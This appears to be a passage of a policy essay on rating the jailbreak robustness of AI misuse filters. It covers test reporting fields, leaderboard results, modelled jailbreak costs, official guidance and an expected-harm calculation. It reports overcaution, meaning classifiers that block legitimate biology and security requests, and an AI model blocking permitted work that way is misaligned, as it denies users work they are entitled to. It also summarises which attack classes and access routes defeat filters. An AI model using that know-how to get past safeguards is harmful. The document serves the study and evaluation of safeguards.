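On the harmless prompts, Sonnet 4.6 mostly went wrong on questions close to the dangerous ones, and ten of the 24 harmless themes are of that kind. A school pupil asking about cell division would therefore get an answer far more than 76.3% of the time, while a virologist might get one less often. Testers who want to know how a filter affects its actual users would need a sample of ordinary requests as well as borderline ones.

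Overall scores can also hide a failure to refuse dangerous prompts. The four models that refused dangerous prompts most often did badly on one dangerous theme, which the researchers don't name. Some answered as many as 83% of the prompts on that theme, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. An attacker interested in that theme would gain a lot from a filter that scored 96% overall.

BioTIER doesn't include jailbreaks or check whether answers are accurate, so a high refusal score isn't evidence that a filter can stop an attacker who tries to get around it. Its harmless prompts would be more useful alongside an attack test like FAR.AI's, as long as both tests used the same filter settings on the same day. Otherwise a developer could run the attack test with a strict filter and the harmless prompts with a loose one.

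### Safety margins and what they cost

Strict and loose settings differ mainly in the width of the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more legitimate users.

Anthropic's draft sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited requests, such as help with ransomware. For now, they should also block high-risk requests, such as writing exploits, which security professionals do legitimately. They should usually allow low-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and harmless ones, such as fixing a known bug. In practice, the safety margin covers a large share of low-risk requests and some harmless ones.

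The margin makes a filter stronger, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier may unlock nothing worse than a request in the margin. But if testers count every normally blocked request that gets through as a failure, widening the margin creates more possible failures even though it makes the filter safer. Anthropic places Amazon's finding in the margin. Testers can avoid this problem if they define a failure by the harm the answer could do, whether or not the classifier was supposed to block the request.

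Stricter filters hinder legitimate users. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* had already described the model's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

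The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked, then narrowed the filter on August 7. The narrower filter still blocked requests in fields such as virology and toxicology, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, so the clean result in biology came from something close to the filter that blocks everything. The leaderboard has no test with harmless requests that could have revealed this, and the result may not hold for the filter that Anthropic introduced in August.

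## What developers and official guidance report today

A customer who wants to know how hard a filter is to break usually has to start with the developer's system card. To support a rating, the card would need to include the attacker's resources and access, the classes of attack, the effort testers spent, their definition of failure, the result with its uncertainty, the rate of over-refusal, and the version tested. Developers now publish many of these, but seldom all of them for the same test.

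### Eight fields in two system cards

The table shows the eight fields for two cards from September 2026. It covers OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra and what Anthropic reports in its executive summary about the cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra, jailbreak tests | Claude Fable 5.1, executive summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's resources | Attacking programs, with a budget of *n* attempts in the adaptive test | Blank |
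| Access | The model without its production safeguards | The public deployment |
| Attack classes | Fixed prompts; adaptive attacks over several turns | Blank |
| Effort spent | Number of attempts in the adaptive test; no hours or money | Blank |
| Definition of failure | Unsafe help, scored in the adaptive test by whether it could meaningfully assist a harmful request | A jailbreak of "critical severity" |
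| Result | Refusal rates with 95% intervals; worst case over *n* attempts | None found |
| Over-refusal | A chart of helpfulness on legitimate requests | Fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, more than Opus 5; no figures |
| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic discusses robustness testing at greater length in the body of its card, so the blanks in the right-hand column apply only to the summary. The blanks still matter because people will quote the summary, and readers can't tell from "no critical jailbreak found" how much effort went into looking for one.

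OpenAI's adaptive test comes closest to a rating, because OpenAI plots how often the model withstands attack at each number of attempts. A reader can choose a number of attempts and look up the result. But the test leaves out the production classifiers, so its results are for a deployment that OpenAI doesn't offer to the public.

The 95% intervals on the fixed prompts are also easy to misread. If a model refuses 97.3% of 1,000 prompts, the interval is about one percentage point either way. That is roughly how far the score might move with another 1,000 prompts from the same attacking programs, but a new kind of attack could move it much further.

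The two companies also measure over-refusal at different layers. OpenAI ran its safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards, so its chart probably leaves out legitimate requests that only a classifier would block. A biologist using the product would be affected by both the model's refusals and the classifier's blocks. Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

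Anthropic's method is better for estimating the burden on actual users, though it probably misses some of them. Security professionals who had stopped using Claude because of its filters wouldn't appear in the traffic.

Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of its scale on a test of coverage, the share of harmful cyber exchanges they flag. This test is necessary because a classifier that misses plain requests won't stop disguised ones. But Anthropic treats coverage and resistance to attack separately, and raters can't use a perfect coverage score to fill in the attack fields of a rating.

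### 700,000 hours of searching

Developers sometimes report large amounts of testing effort. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, counted as hours on an A100, an older data-centre chip. At a hypothetical rental price of $1.50 an hour, the search would cost about $1 million, or 35 times the budget of an attacker with $30,000.

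OpenAI later described improving its safeguards' coverage of universal jailbreaks that its automated red-teaming had found, so this total is not a lower bound from a failed search. A customer would need to know how many hours of searching came before the first jailbreak, and how many have passed since the last fix without another. A search that found its first jailbreak after 500 hours and its fiftieth after 700,000 has the same total as one that found a single jailbreak after 700,000 hours.

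Results also need a description of the test set. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the failure rate fell about fivefold. On the fixed biology prompts in the system card, the rate fell about 35-fold between the same two models. Both comparisons favour Astra, but neither multiple is a sensible measure of how much stronger it is.

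*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Three language models rechecked every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Both tested models resisted most attacks, but according to the study, the remaining weakness is larger than aggregate figures suggest.

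The choice of denominator can produce this kind of difference. The study involved hundreds of thousands of attempts, an average of dozens per request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, about 22% of requests would have succeeded at least once after 25 attempts. A developer could correctly report that 99% of attempts failed, and a critic could correctly report that the attacks worked on more than a fifth of requests. The result field should therefore give the success rate both per attempt and per request.

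### The version tested and the version on sale

On 3 September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most robust frontier model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days later, and its resistance to jailbreaks had worsened during development. OpenAI responded by adjusting the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on the new system card. Mowshowitz describes the regression as partly mitigated and credits OpenAI for reporting it plainly.

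A rating carried over from the September model would therefore have overstated the protection. The adjustment may also have increased over-refusal, so testers would have to repeat both measurements.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on threat modelling, with a separate part on biological and chemical threats. That is a natural place to describe the attacker. A rating would also require testers to count attempts by an attacker who fits that description.

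SecureBio's record of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of how to report versions, because SecureBio identifies which variant produced each result. The variants shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later, including that the early version failed to refuse requests about evading DNA screening. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model came out on 17 November.

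SecureBio had a week with the updated candidates before its final report was due, which is enough time to rerun a set of questions but not much time to look for a new kind of attack.

Some tests that look relevant to a filter rating don't cover the filters. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models could break into a realistic company network without human help. The testers had turned the cyber safeguards off, and they warn in the abstract that the results don't reflect public deployments. A customer can learn from this test what a successful jailbreak might unlock, but not how hard it would be to find one.

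The definition of failure can also change between versions. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards often blocked. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to need that technique. A prompt that only got Fable 5 to examine source code might have counted as a minor jailbreak in June, but by September it would have been an ordinary request. If testers found fewer jailbreaks in the newer version, part of the reason could be that Anthropic had narrowed what the safeguards were meant to block.

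A narrower list of what to block may be the better policy, so using one isn't necessarily a trick. Anthropic has published what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. A rating should give the date of the list it uses.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than for version 5.1 and expanded programmes for vetted biologists and security professionals. The lower price would reduce any jailbreak cost stated in dollars, and the expanded programmes let more people use the model with looser safeguards.

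### What the guidance asks for

The most directly useful official guidance comes from the UK. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably with the threat actors and any assumptions.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. These include measures that block harmful behaviour, measures that keep attackers out of the system, and measures that keep the other two working over time.
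3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify deployment, and show the reasoning to outside reviewers.

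The accompanying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template that turns these steps into questions for the developer. Anyone designing a rating could start from it, because the first step produces much of the threat envelope and the fourth covers expiry.

The five steps don't produce a common scale, because each developer writes its own requirements and then argues that it has met them. One company might require its filter to resist a novice for a week, and another might require its filter to resist a skilled team for a month. Both could follow the guidance fully and conclude that their safeguards were sufficient. A customer would have to read both arguments closely to see that the second company had claimed much more.

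American guidance is broader. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The draft sets seven voluntary objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it. It cites a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked the same month the draft came out.

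NIST describes safeguards as often "brittle" and acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether they would be adequate under real conditions. It also warns that a company may be unable to match an attacker's time, resources or rare expertise, and that imitating an attack realistically could itself be dangerous or unethical.

These are good reasons to doubt that a test shows what real attackers will do, but they are weaker objections to a conditional rating, which reports what a stated team achieved with stated resources. NIST's concern still applies once someone uses the rating to decide that a model is safe to release.

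The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories commit to safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, and to considering how they release the model. They also have to assess whether someone could get around those measures.

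The Code is most explicit about attackers in its section on stolen weights, which requires a developer to set a security goal naming the threat actors it intends to resist, such as outside criminals and insiders. Filter ratings need a similar goal that names attackers who use the ordinary interface, whom RAND's categories also leave out.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how far third parties were involved.

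Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets an acceptable attack success rate. Under the Code, developers send a full report to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary, while SB 53 requires publication but allows redactions. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for both, so one well-designed section on safeguards in a system card could probably satisfy both.

For now, a developer can meet these rules with a long document that leaves several of the eight fields blank. GovAI's proposed common standard for biological safeguards is meant to make such documents comparable.

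### Borrowing from STREAM

Developers already report some capability tests in the detail that a filter rating would need. For a biology trial of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported 16 participants in each of two scenarios and used 16 hours as the yardstick for the task, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one scenario, 13 of the 16 said they couldn't have finished within that time without the model. Readers can see who took part and what they were comparing, and can decide how much weight to give participants' opinions of their own work.

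STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to make this kind of detail routine for chemical and biological capability tests. It groups its questions under six headings, and the right-hand column below shows one way to adapt them to tests of safeguards.

| STREAM heading | What a safeguards report could include |
| --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | The attacker and the harm that the filter should stop, and the result that would count as inadequate |
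| Test construction and grading | The number of harmful requests, the pass mark for an answer, and the grader's error rates |
| Elicitation | The hours, queries and classes of attack, and what the testers knew about the filter |
| Model performance | The success rate per attempt and per request, with intervals |
| Baselines | The same attacks on a comparison model |
| Interpretation | The developer's conclusion, and what evidence would change it |

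Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance in a capability test, needs the most adaptation for safeguards tests. In a capability test, too little effort makes the model look less dangerous than it is. In a safeguards test, a weak attack makes the filter look stronger than it is. Both errors benefit the developer, and both kinds of report need enough detail for a reader to notice when testers didn't try hard.

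The adapted headings would also need a place for over-refusal, such as a filter wrongly turning away a student, because capability tests have no equivalent error.

A reporting standard is easier to agree on than a rating because developers don't have to accept a common threshold. It also does less, because a company could meet it with a complete, honest report on a filter that fails in ten minutes. But nobody can issue ratings without such reports, and the standard would show when two companies had tested against very different attackers.

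### A twenty-point gap

MLCommons has taken a different approach, with one test for many systems. Its jailbreak benchmark, which it released as version 0.5 in October 2025, sends hazardous prompts to a system twice. The first time, they are in plain form, and the share of safe responses is the baseline score. The second time, known jailbreak techniques disguise the prompts. The resilience gap is the difference:

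resilience gap = baseline score − score under attack

The average gap was about 20 percentage points for systems that take only text and about 25 points for systems that take both text and images. Images may explain part of the difference, since they give an attacker a second place to hide a request, but the two groups also contained different systems and faced different attacks.

The gap is a good measure of how far ordinary safety scores overstate a system's behaviour under attack. It is a poor way to choose between systems. Consider two invented ones:

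| System | Baseline score | Score under attack | Resilience gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| B | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

System B has a much smaller gap than System A but gives unsafe answers to 45% of disguised prompts, compared with 25% for A. B looks resilient because it already failed often without an attack. A model that answered every hazardous request would have a perfect gap of zero. Publishing the scores with and without the attack solves this problem, and anyone who quotes the gap should quote both.

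Publishing both scores doesn't solve the problem of averaging over attacks. Suppose a benchmark uses ten techniques against a system with a baseline of 100%. If nine of them never work and the tenth always does, the score under attack is 90% and the gap is 10 points, but anyone who knows the tenth technique has a universal jailbreak. A system that failed on a tenth of the prompts under every technique would have the same gap, but an attacker couldn't rely on any single technique.

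A stated envelope would distinguish these two systems by giving the result for each class of attack and the cost of the cheapest attack that works. It would also specify whether the attacks were static and how many tries the attacker had. MLCommons followed the benchmark with a taxonomy of attacks in 2026. If testers adopt shared names for classes of attack, readers will at least be able to tell whether two laboratories left the same class untested.

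### Publishing the effort without the attack

Developers leave out details for two main reasons. First, a description of a working attack helps the next attacker, and even a description of the defences may show where to look for a weak point. Second, some information about safeguards is commercially sensitive. The AI Security Institute accepts this, and suggests that developers share such information with only some of the parties involved and publish redacted versions of their reasoning.

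Both concerns are legitimate, and official rules allow for them. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the developer has to describe and justify the redactions as far as those four interests allow. The EU Code lets developers remove sensitive material from their public summaries. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its regular risk report, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of the redactions.

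But most of the eight fields don't require a description of the attack. A statement such as "Four experts spent 300 hours on the public API and found one universal jailbreak, which the developer has since blocked" gives an attacker no technique to copy, and a customer would still learn far more from it than from "extensive red-teaming". OpenAI's figure of 700,000 hours and FAR.AI's counts of attempts and successes show that organisations can publish such numbers about named models.

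A developer might object that the numbers help attackers. They do, because an attacker who knew that one filter lasted five hours and another ten minutes would know which to try. A TL-15 label on a safe helps burglars in the same way. But the numbers probably help customers more, because an attacker can find the weaker AI model by trying both, whereas most customers can't run a competent attack.

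The argument for secrecy is stronger when the result points to a specific hole. "Requests split across several accounts: not tested" may encourage attackers to try that method, and "automated search: succeeded in two hours" may encourage them more if the hole is still open. A developer could give those rows to regulators and large customers first, then publish them after a fix. OpenAI already reproduces reported jailbreaks, blocks them and tests again, so the retest would be a good time to publish.

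Delaying disclosure is harder to justify when no fix is coming. If a developer has known for six months that an easy class of attack works, determined attackers may well have found it too, and customers who rely on the filter have the greatest need to know.

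## Turning test results into a rating and a decision

A customer or regulator with complete test results still has to decide whether the filter is good enough. Raters could reduce the results to a single pass mark, arrange them as a ladder of levels, or keep them in a table with one cell for each access level and class of attack. The pass mark and the ladder are easier to use than the table, but they leave out facts some customers need.

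### One pass mark

Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a pass mark called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. To meet it, a model has to resist a set of common static jailbreaks, alone and in combination, on requests about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

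FAR.AI treats a failed test as informative but doesn't take a pass to certify that a model is safe. When a model fails, the testers can demonstrate the hole they found, whereas a pass means only that one search didn't find any. Grading errors widen this difference, because FAR.AI's automatic grader missed nearly a quarter of real jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only about 2% of other responses. A model is therefore much more likely to pass by mistake than to fail by mistake.

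FAR.AI based its bar on what developers can already do. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard*, several developers already use the necessary defences in production and have described them publicly. AASHTO similarly set a stricter limit for lamp posts because manufacturers could meet it. Such a bar shows whether a developer has fallen behind its peers, but a model could clear it and still pose an unacceptable risk.

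The standard may also be harder to meet than FAR.AI suggests. FAR.AI writes that developers can meet it "simply by implementing best-practice defenses", but also attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI its layered defences with ChatGPT Agent two months later. A company that started today could make no mistakes and still fall short of the standard for some time.

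A single pass mark also doesn't show how badly a model failed. As the standard is worded, a model with just one readily discoverable jailbreak that works reliably would get the same failing verdict as Grok 4.5, for which the expert found 385. A single mark is acceptable for a minimum requirement, but a customer choosing between two models that both pass, or both fail, needs more detail.

### A ladder of levels

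GovAI's report on biological misuse goes further than a minimum. GovAI makes seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Judge the safeguards of each major deployment separately, instead of once per model.
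4. Specify how the requirements become stricter as the model becomes more helpful for biological misuse.
5. Report how new findings change the assessment.
6. Set up trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other oversight wherever such a programme relaxes the model's restrictions.

GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine results for all of a deployment's safeguards, including access controls and monitoring after release. Evaluators would use these levels to judge whether the deployment is adequately protected against different attackers. GovAI describes the framework behind them as preliminary.

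Levels work fairly well for road barriers because the higher ones include the lower ones. A barrier at MASH level 5 has also passed the car and pickup tests of level 3. Results for AI filters don't necessarily follow this pattern, as the two invented filters below show. The table gives the hours the same red team needed to find a universal jailbreak.

| Filter | Through the public API | Through the fine-tuning service | Shortest time | Average time |
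| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 102 hours |
| B | 20 hours | 100 hours | 20 hours | 60 hours |

Suppose level 1 requires 1 hour, level 2 requires 10 and level 3 requires 100. If raters use the shortest time, filter A gets level 1 and filter B gets level 2. A bank that doesn't offer fine-tuning would then choose B, although B lasts only a tenth as long as A against the attackers the bank faces.

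Using the average doesn't solve the problem, because filter A would then get level 3 and filter B level 2. A company that lets its customers fine-tune the model would choose A, which breaks in 4 hours, over B, which lasts 100 hours.

GovAI's third recommendation, that raters judge each deployment separately, removes much of this difficulty because the fine-tuning column then doesn't count towards the bank's rating. The bank decides which kinds of access to offer, so results for different access levels should stay separate.

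Classes of attack need the opposite treatment, because the attacker chooses among them. If a filter withstands 200 hours of automated search but only 5 hours of attack by human experts, an attacker who can afford the experts will hire them. Within each access level, the rating should therefore be based on the cheapest successful attack within the stated budget, as it is in the European standard for safes. A table with one row per access level could give a single grade at the end of each row, if testers have filled in the whole row.

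Sorting costs into levels can also hide assumptions. FAR.AI sorts its modelled costs into "Weak" below $500, "Moderate" up to $5,000 and "Strong" above that. For cyber, the same Gemini 3.1 Pro filter is Moderate at $581 if the attacker drops bad candidates early, but Strong at $6,200 if the attacker fully tests each one. A customer who saw only "Strong" wouldn't know that the rating depends on the attacker being wasteful.

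Levels defined in words are no easier to apply. Anterola and colleagues compared developers' thresholds for biological risk, including Anthropic's upper one, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help" certain attackers cause a catastrophe worse than COVID-19. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 to be below this threshold, but acknowledged that if one took the wording at face value, many models already gave significant help to people working on novel weapons.

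Whatever form the rating takes, over-refusal should have its own column. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, FORTRESS, ranks models by how readily they produce harmful content and shows each model's over-refusal score in parentheses. A model can still rank first by refusing too much, but readers can see this from its over-refusal score.

### A specimen label for Gemini 3.1 Pro

The label below is for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google has since released its successor, Gemini 4. The attack results come from FAR.AI, and the figure for harmless requests comes from SecureBio's BioTIER test. "Not tested" means that neither of these tests covered that cell, though someone else may have tested it.

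| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning setting |
| Date of attack tests | Week of June 29, 2026 |
| Attacker | Has FAR.AI's toolkit and pays only for queries; no limit stated on accounts |
| Attacks | 1,000 random and 500 expert-built static attacks |
| Definition of failure | Usable help on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a domain |
| Modelled cost of a universal jailbreak | Chemical $307, explosives $316, radiological and nuclear $393, cyber $581 |
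| Biology | No universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks |
| Grader's errors on this model | Missed 24.7% of real jailbreaks; wrongly flagged 4.6% of other responses |
| Harmless requests | About 96% or more of 144 biology prompts answered in July 2026; other domains not tested |

The second part of the label gives the result for each combination of access and attack.

| Access | Static attacks | Automated adaptive search | Human experts who adapt |
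| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer chat | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| API, conversation only | Failed: 18 random and 231 expert-built universal jailbreaks | Not tested | Not tested |
| API, model working as an agent | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning service, if offered | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Only one of the twelve cells has a result, but it is enough to fail the API deployment. An attacker who can adapt can also use the static attacks that already work, so the other two cells in that row can't be better. The biology entry is much weaker evidence because the grader missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks in FAR.AI's sample.

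Empty cells matter more for a model that passed. A label for Claude Fable 5 would show "none found" under static attacks, which could easily make the model look safer than it is. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which reports on the same 7,826 harmful requests as the outside study described earlier, found that static disguises almost always failed against the two models. The models remained vulnerable mainly to adaptive attacks, which kept revising their prompts.

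Fable 5 would also have fewer empty cells than Gemini does here. In its June system card for the model, Anthropic reports robustness tests by the UK AI Security Institute, bug bounty participants and its own red team. It concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A label that included those tests would have to mark which results apply only to cyber, so that nobody read them as evidence about biology.

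### From hours of effort to expected harm

The Gemini label alone does not show whether Google should have released the model. US officials faced a similar decision about Fable 5 in June 2026 and had no agreed measure to use. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials raised concerns about Fable 5's safeguards in informal talks, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says evaluators need a way to set thresholds on safeguard measurements for a given level of risk.

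Clymer and colleagues show one way to do this in their example safety case. They start with the red team's results and end with an estimate of how much harm the model adds:

1. Each member of the red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, in any order. The developer draws an effort curve for each person, which relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. Answers score from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the unfiltered model.
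2. The developer adds time for account bans, then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods than the team worked.
3. Experts estimate a time-cost curve, which gives a novice's chance of causing the harm after a given amount of work. They draw one curve for a world without the model and another for a world with the unfiltered model.
4. The developer delays the second curve by the time it takes to evade the filter.
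5. Experts estimate a willingness-to-pay distribution, which describes how long different novices would keep trying. The payment here is time, not money.

The fourth step has a simple formula:

chance with filter after (r ÷ Q + E) weeks = chance without filter after r ÷ Q weeks

Here r is the number of requests the novice has completed, Q is the number completed per week with the unfiltered model, and E is the total time spent evading safeguards for those requests. The novice reaches the same chance of success, but E weeks later.

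The expected harm in each world is then:

expected harm = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The average runs over the willingness-to-pay distribution. The harm that the model adds is the result with the filtered model minus the result with no model. (In the printed version of the paper, the formula for the world without the model contains the success curve for the unfiltered model, which must be a slip.)

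All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten novices a year attempt an attack, and each success would cost $1 billion in damage. Five give up after 4 weeks, three after 12 and two after 24. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without the model and 0.5 points with the unfiltered model. Finding a universal jailbreak takes 8 weeks, after which the model answers everything.

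| Weeks the novice will spend | Novices | Chance with no model | Chance with unfiltered model | Chance with filtered model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 0.4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 3 | 1.2% | 6% | 2% |
| 24 | 2 | 2.4% | 12% | 8% |
| Expected damage per year | | $104 million | $520 million | $240 million |

The novice with 12 weeks spends 8 of them on the jailbreak and has 4 left, which gives a 2% chance of success. The novices with 4 weeks never get past the filter. The formula would give them no chance, but they would still have a 0.4% chance without the model, so the table uses that figure. Otherwise the calculation would count attacks that didn't depend on the model as prevented by the filter.

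The model therefore adds $416 million in expected damage per year without the filter and $136 million with it. If the developer had decided beforehand to accept no more than $200 million a year, the filter would be good enough. To meet that threshold, a filter would have to delay these novices by about five and a half weeks, which gives the pass mark for the red team's test.

A five-hour delay would achieve almost nothing here. It is an eighth of a week's work for a novice who works 40 hours a week, and it would cut the expected damage by only about $6 million. Although five hours is much longer than another filter's ten minutes, it is little time to someone prepared to spend months. A real novice might need far longer than AISI's practised team, or might give up without making a serious attempt.

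### How far to trust the calculation

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than none. One uncertain parameter is the number of attempts. With 30 attempts a year instead of 10, the filtered AI model would add $408 million and fail the developer's test, even though neither the AI model nor the filter had changed.

The calculation is more reliable for comparing two filters on the same model. The number of attempts and the harm per success multiply both results equally, so errors in them don't change the filters' ranking or the ratio between their results, though the shape of the curves still matters. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs all the inputs, and inflating every uncertain one for safety also has a downside. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf".

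They also list six assumptions behind their model and acknowledge that some are false. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed, but more people might try if they know a model is easy to jailbreak. Another is that the attempts are independent. If one novice found a jailbreak and posted it online before the other nine began, those nine could skip the 8 weeks of searching, and the added damage in the example would rise from $136 million to $376 million.

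The damage wouldn't rise immediately, because novices would still need time to use the model's help. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared. A developer that could fix its safeguards or restrict access within a month would have acted in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this approach wouldn't work for harms an attacker could cause within days.

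The example also covers only one route to harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of each route by the damage it would cause, then adding the results. A biology filter's rating is relevant to only some of those terms. A good rating would therefore support only part of the safety case. The developer must separately argue that no other route adds much risk, that the requests in the test represent real misuse, and that the safeguards will stay in place after release.

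### Attackers who switch models

In the example, each attacker can use only one model. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models available to them.

If a second model in the example were just as capable but had a filter that took five hours to break, the attackers would switch to it, and the added damage would be about $410 million. Doubling the first filter's delay from 8 weeks to 16, or giving it a better rating, would make no difference.

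FAR.AI proposes that all developers meet a shared minimum standard. If the second developer also had to delay attackers by 8 weeks, the added damage would fall back to $136 million. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its Minimal Standard a condition of public contracts and direct limited testing budgets towards the models and domains that most need scrutiny. Procurement rules would influence a developer less if it doesn't sell to governments, though private customers could require the same standard.

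Models with public weights are a bigger gap, because private copies run without outside filters. So a minimum standard for hosted models doesn't fully resolve the objection once an open-weight model provides the same dangerous help.

But the objection is weaker when models differ in ability. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, could give well-resourced attackers significant help. Attackers who switched to a less capable model would lose some of that help. AISI's comparison of cyber abilities suggests that open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up. A strong filter on the most capable model can therefore reduce total risk during that time, while an equally strong filter on an average model may do very little. This is a good reason to follow GovAI's fourth recommendation and set stricter requirements for more capable models.

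Switching models also takes time and may attract attention. FAR.AI describes a race over whether the attacker finds a vulnerable model before giving up or getting caught. Better filters on most models would give defenders more chances to win that race, even if one weak model remained.

Developers could misuse the weakest-model argument to excuse poor filters. If a competitor released an equally capable model with almost no safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models could drop to zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale. That score would accurately reflect how little each jailbreak added, but if every developer relaxed its filter for that reason, the weakest safeguards available would never improve. A rating based on the effort needed to break a filter avoids this problem because it doesn't change when a competitor does worse.

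### Labels and false confidence

A label could also make people trust a filter more than they should, much as Louisiana's transport department relied on FHWA's letters about road barriers despite their disclaimers.

The usual reply is that people already form strong opinions about filters without knowing the conditions. In the dispute covered by SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, readers who saw only one side could have concluded that Fable 5's filter had failed completely or that it had worked perfectly. A published label could have specified in advance what counted as a break, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute.

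This reply justifies publishing the conditions, but not reducing them to a badge. According to SecureBio, Virginia has ordered a study of a voluntary scheme that would give a seal of approval to AI companies that pass independent checks. A seal is easy to recognise, but it wouldn't show that eleven cells were marked "not tested".

A label could guard against this by listing the untested cells beside the results, and its issuer could forbid sellers to quote only part of it, as FHWA does with its letters. Buyers may still look only for the word "passed". A small trial could check whether they do by giving purchasing staff either a seal or the full table and asking which attacks they thought the filter would stop.

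## Who issues a rating and when it expires

Few people would trust the label for Gemini 3.1 Pro if Google had issued it. The issuer would have to be independent of the developer, have enough access to test the filter properly, and use attacks that the developer hadn't trained the filter to block. It would also have to withdraw the rating once the filter or the attackers had changed too much.

### How sure an auditor can be

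*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the leading developers. A level describes how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards were very poor.

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
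| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The system through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible in January 2026 |
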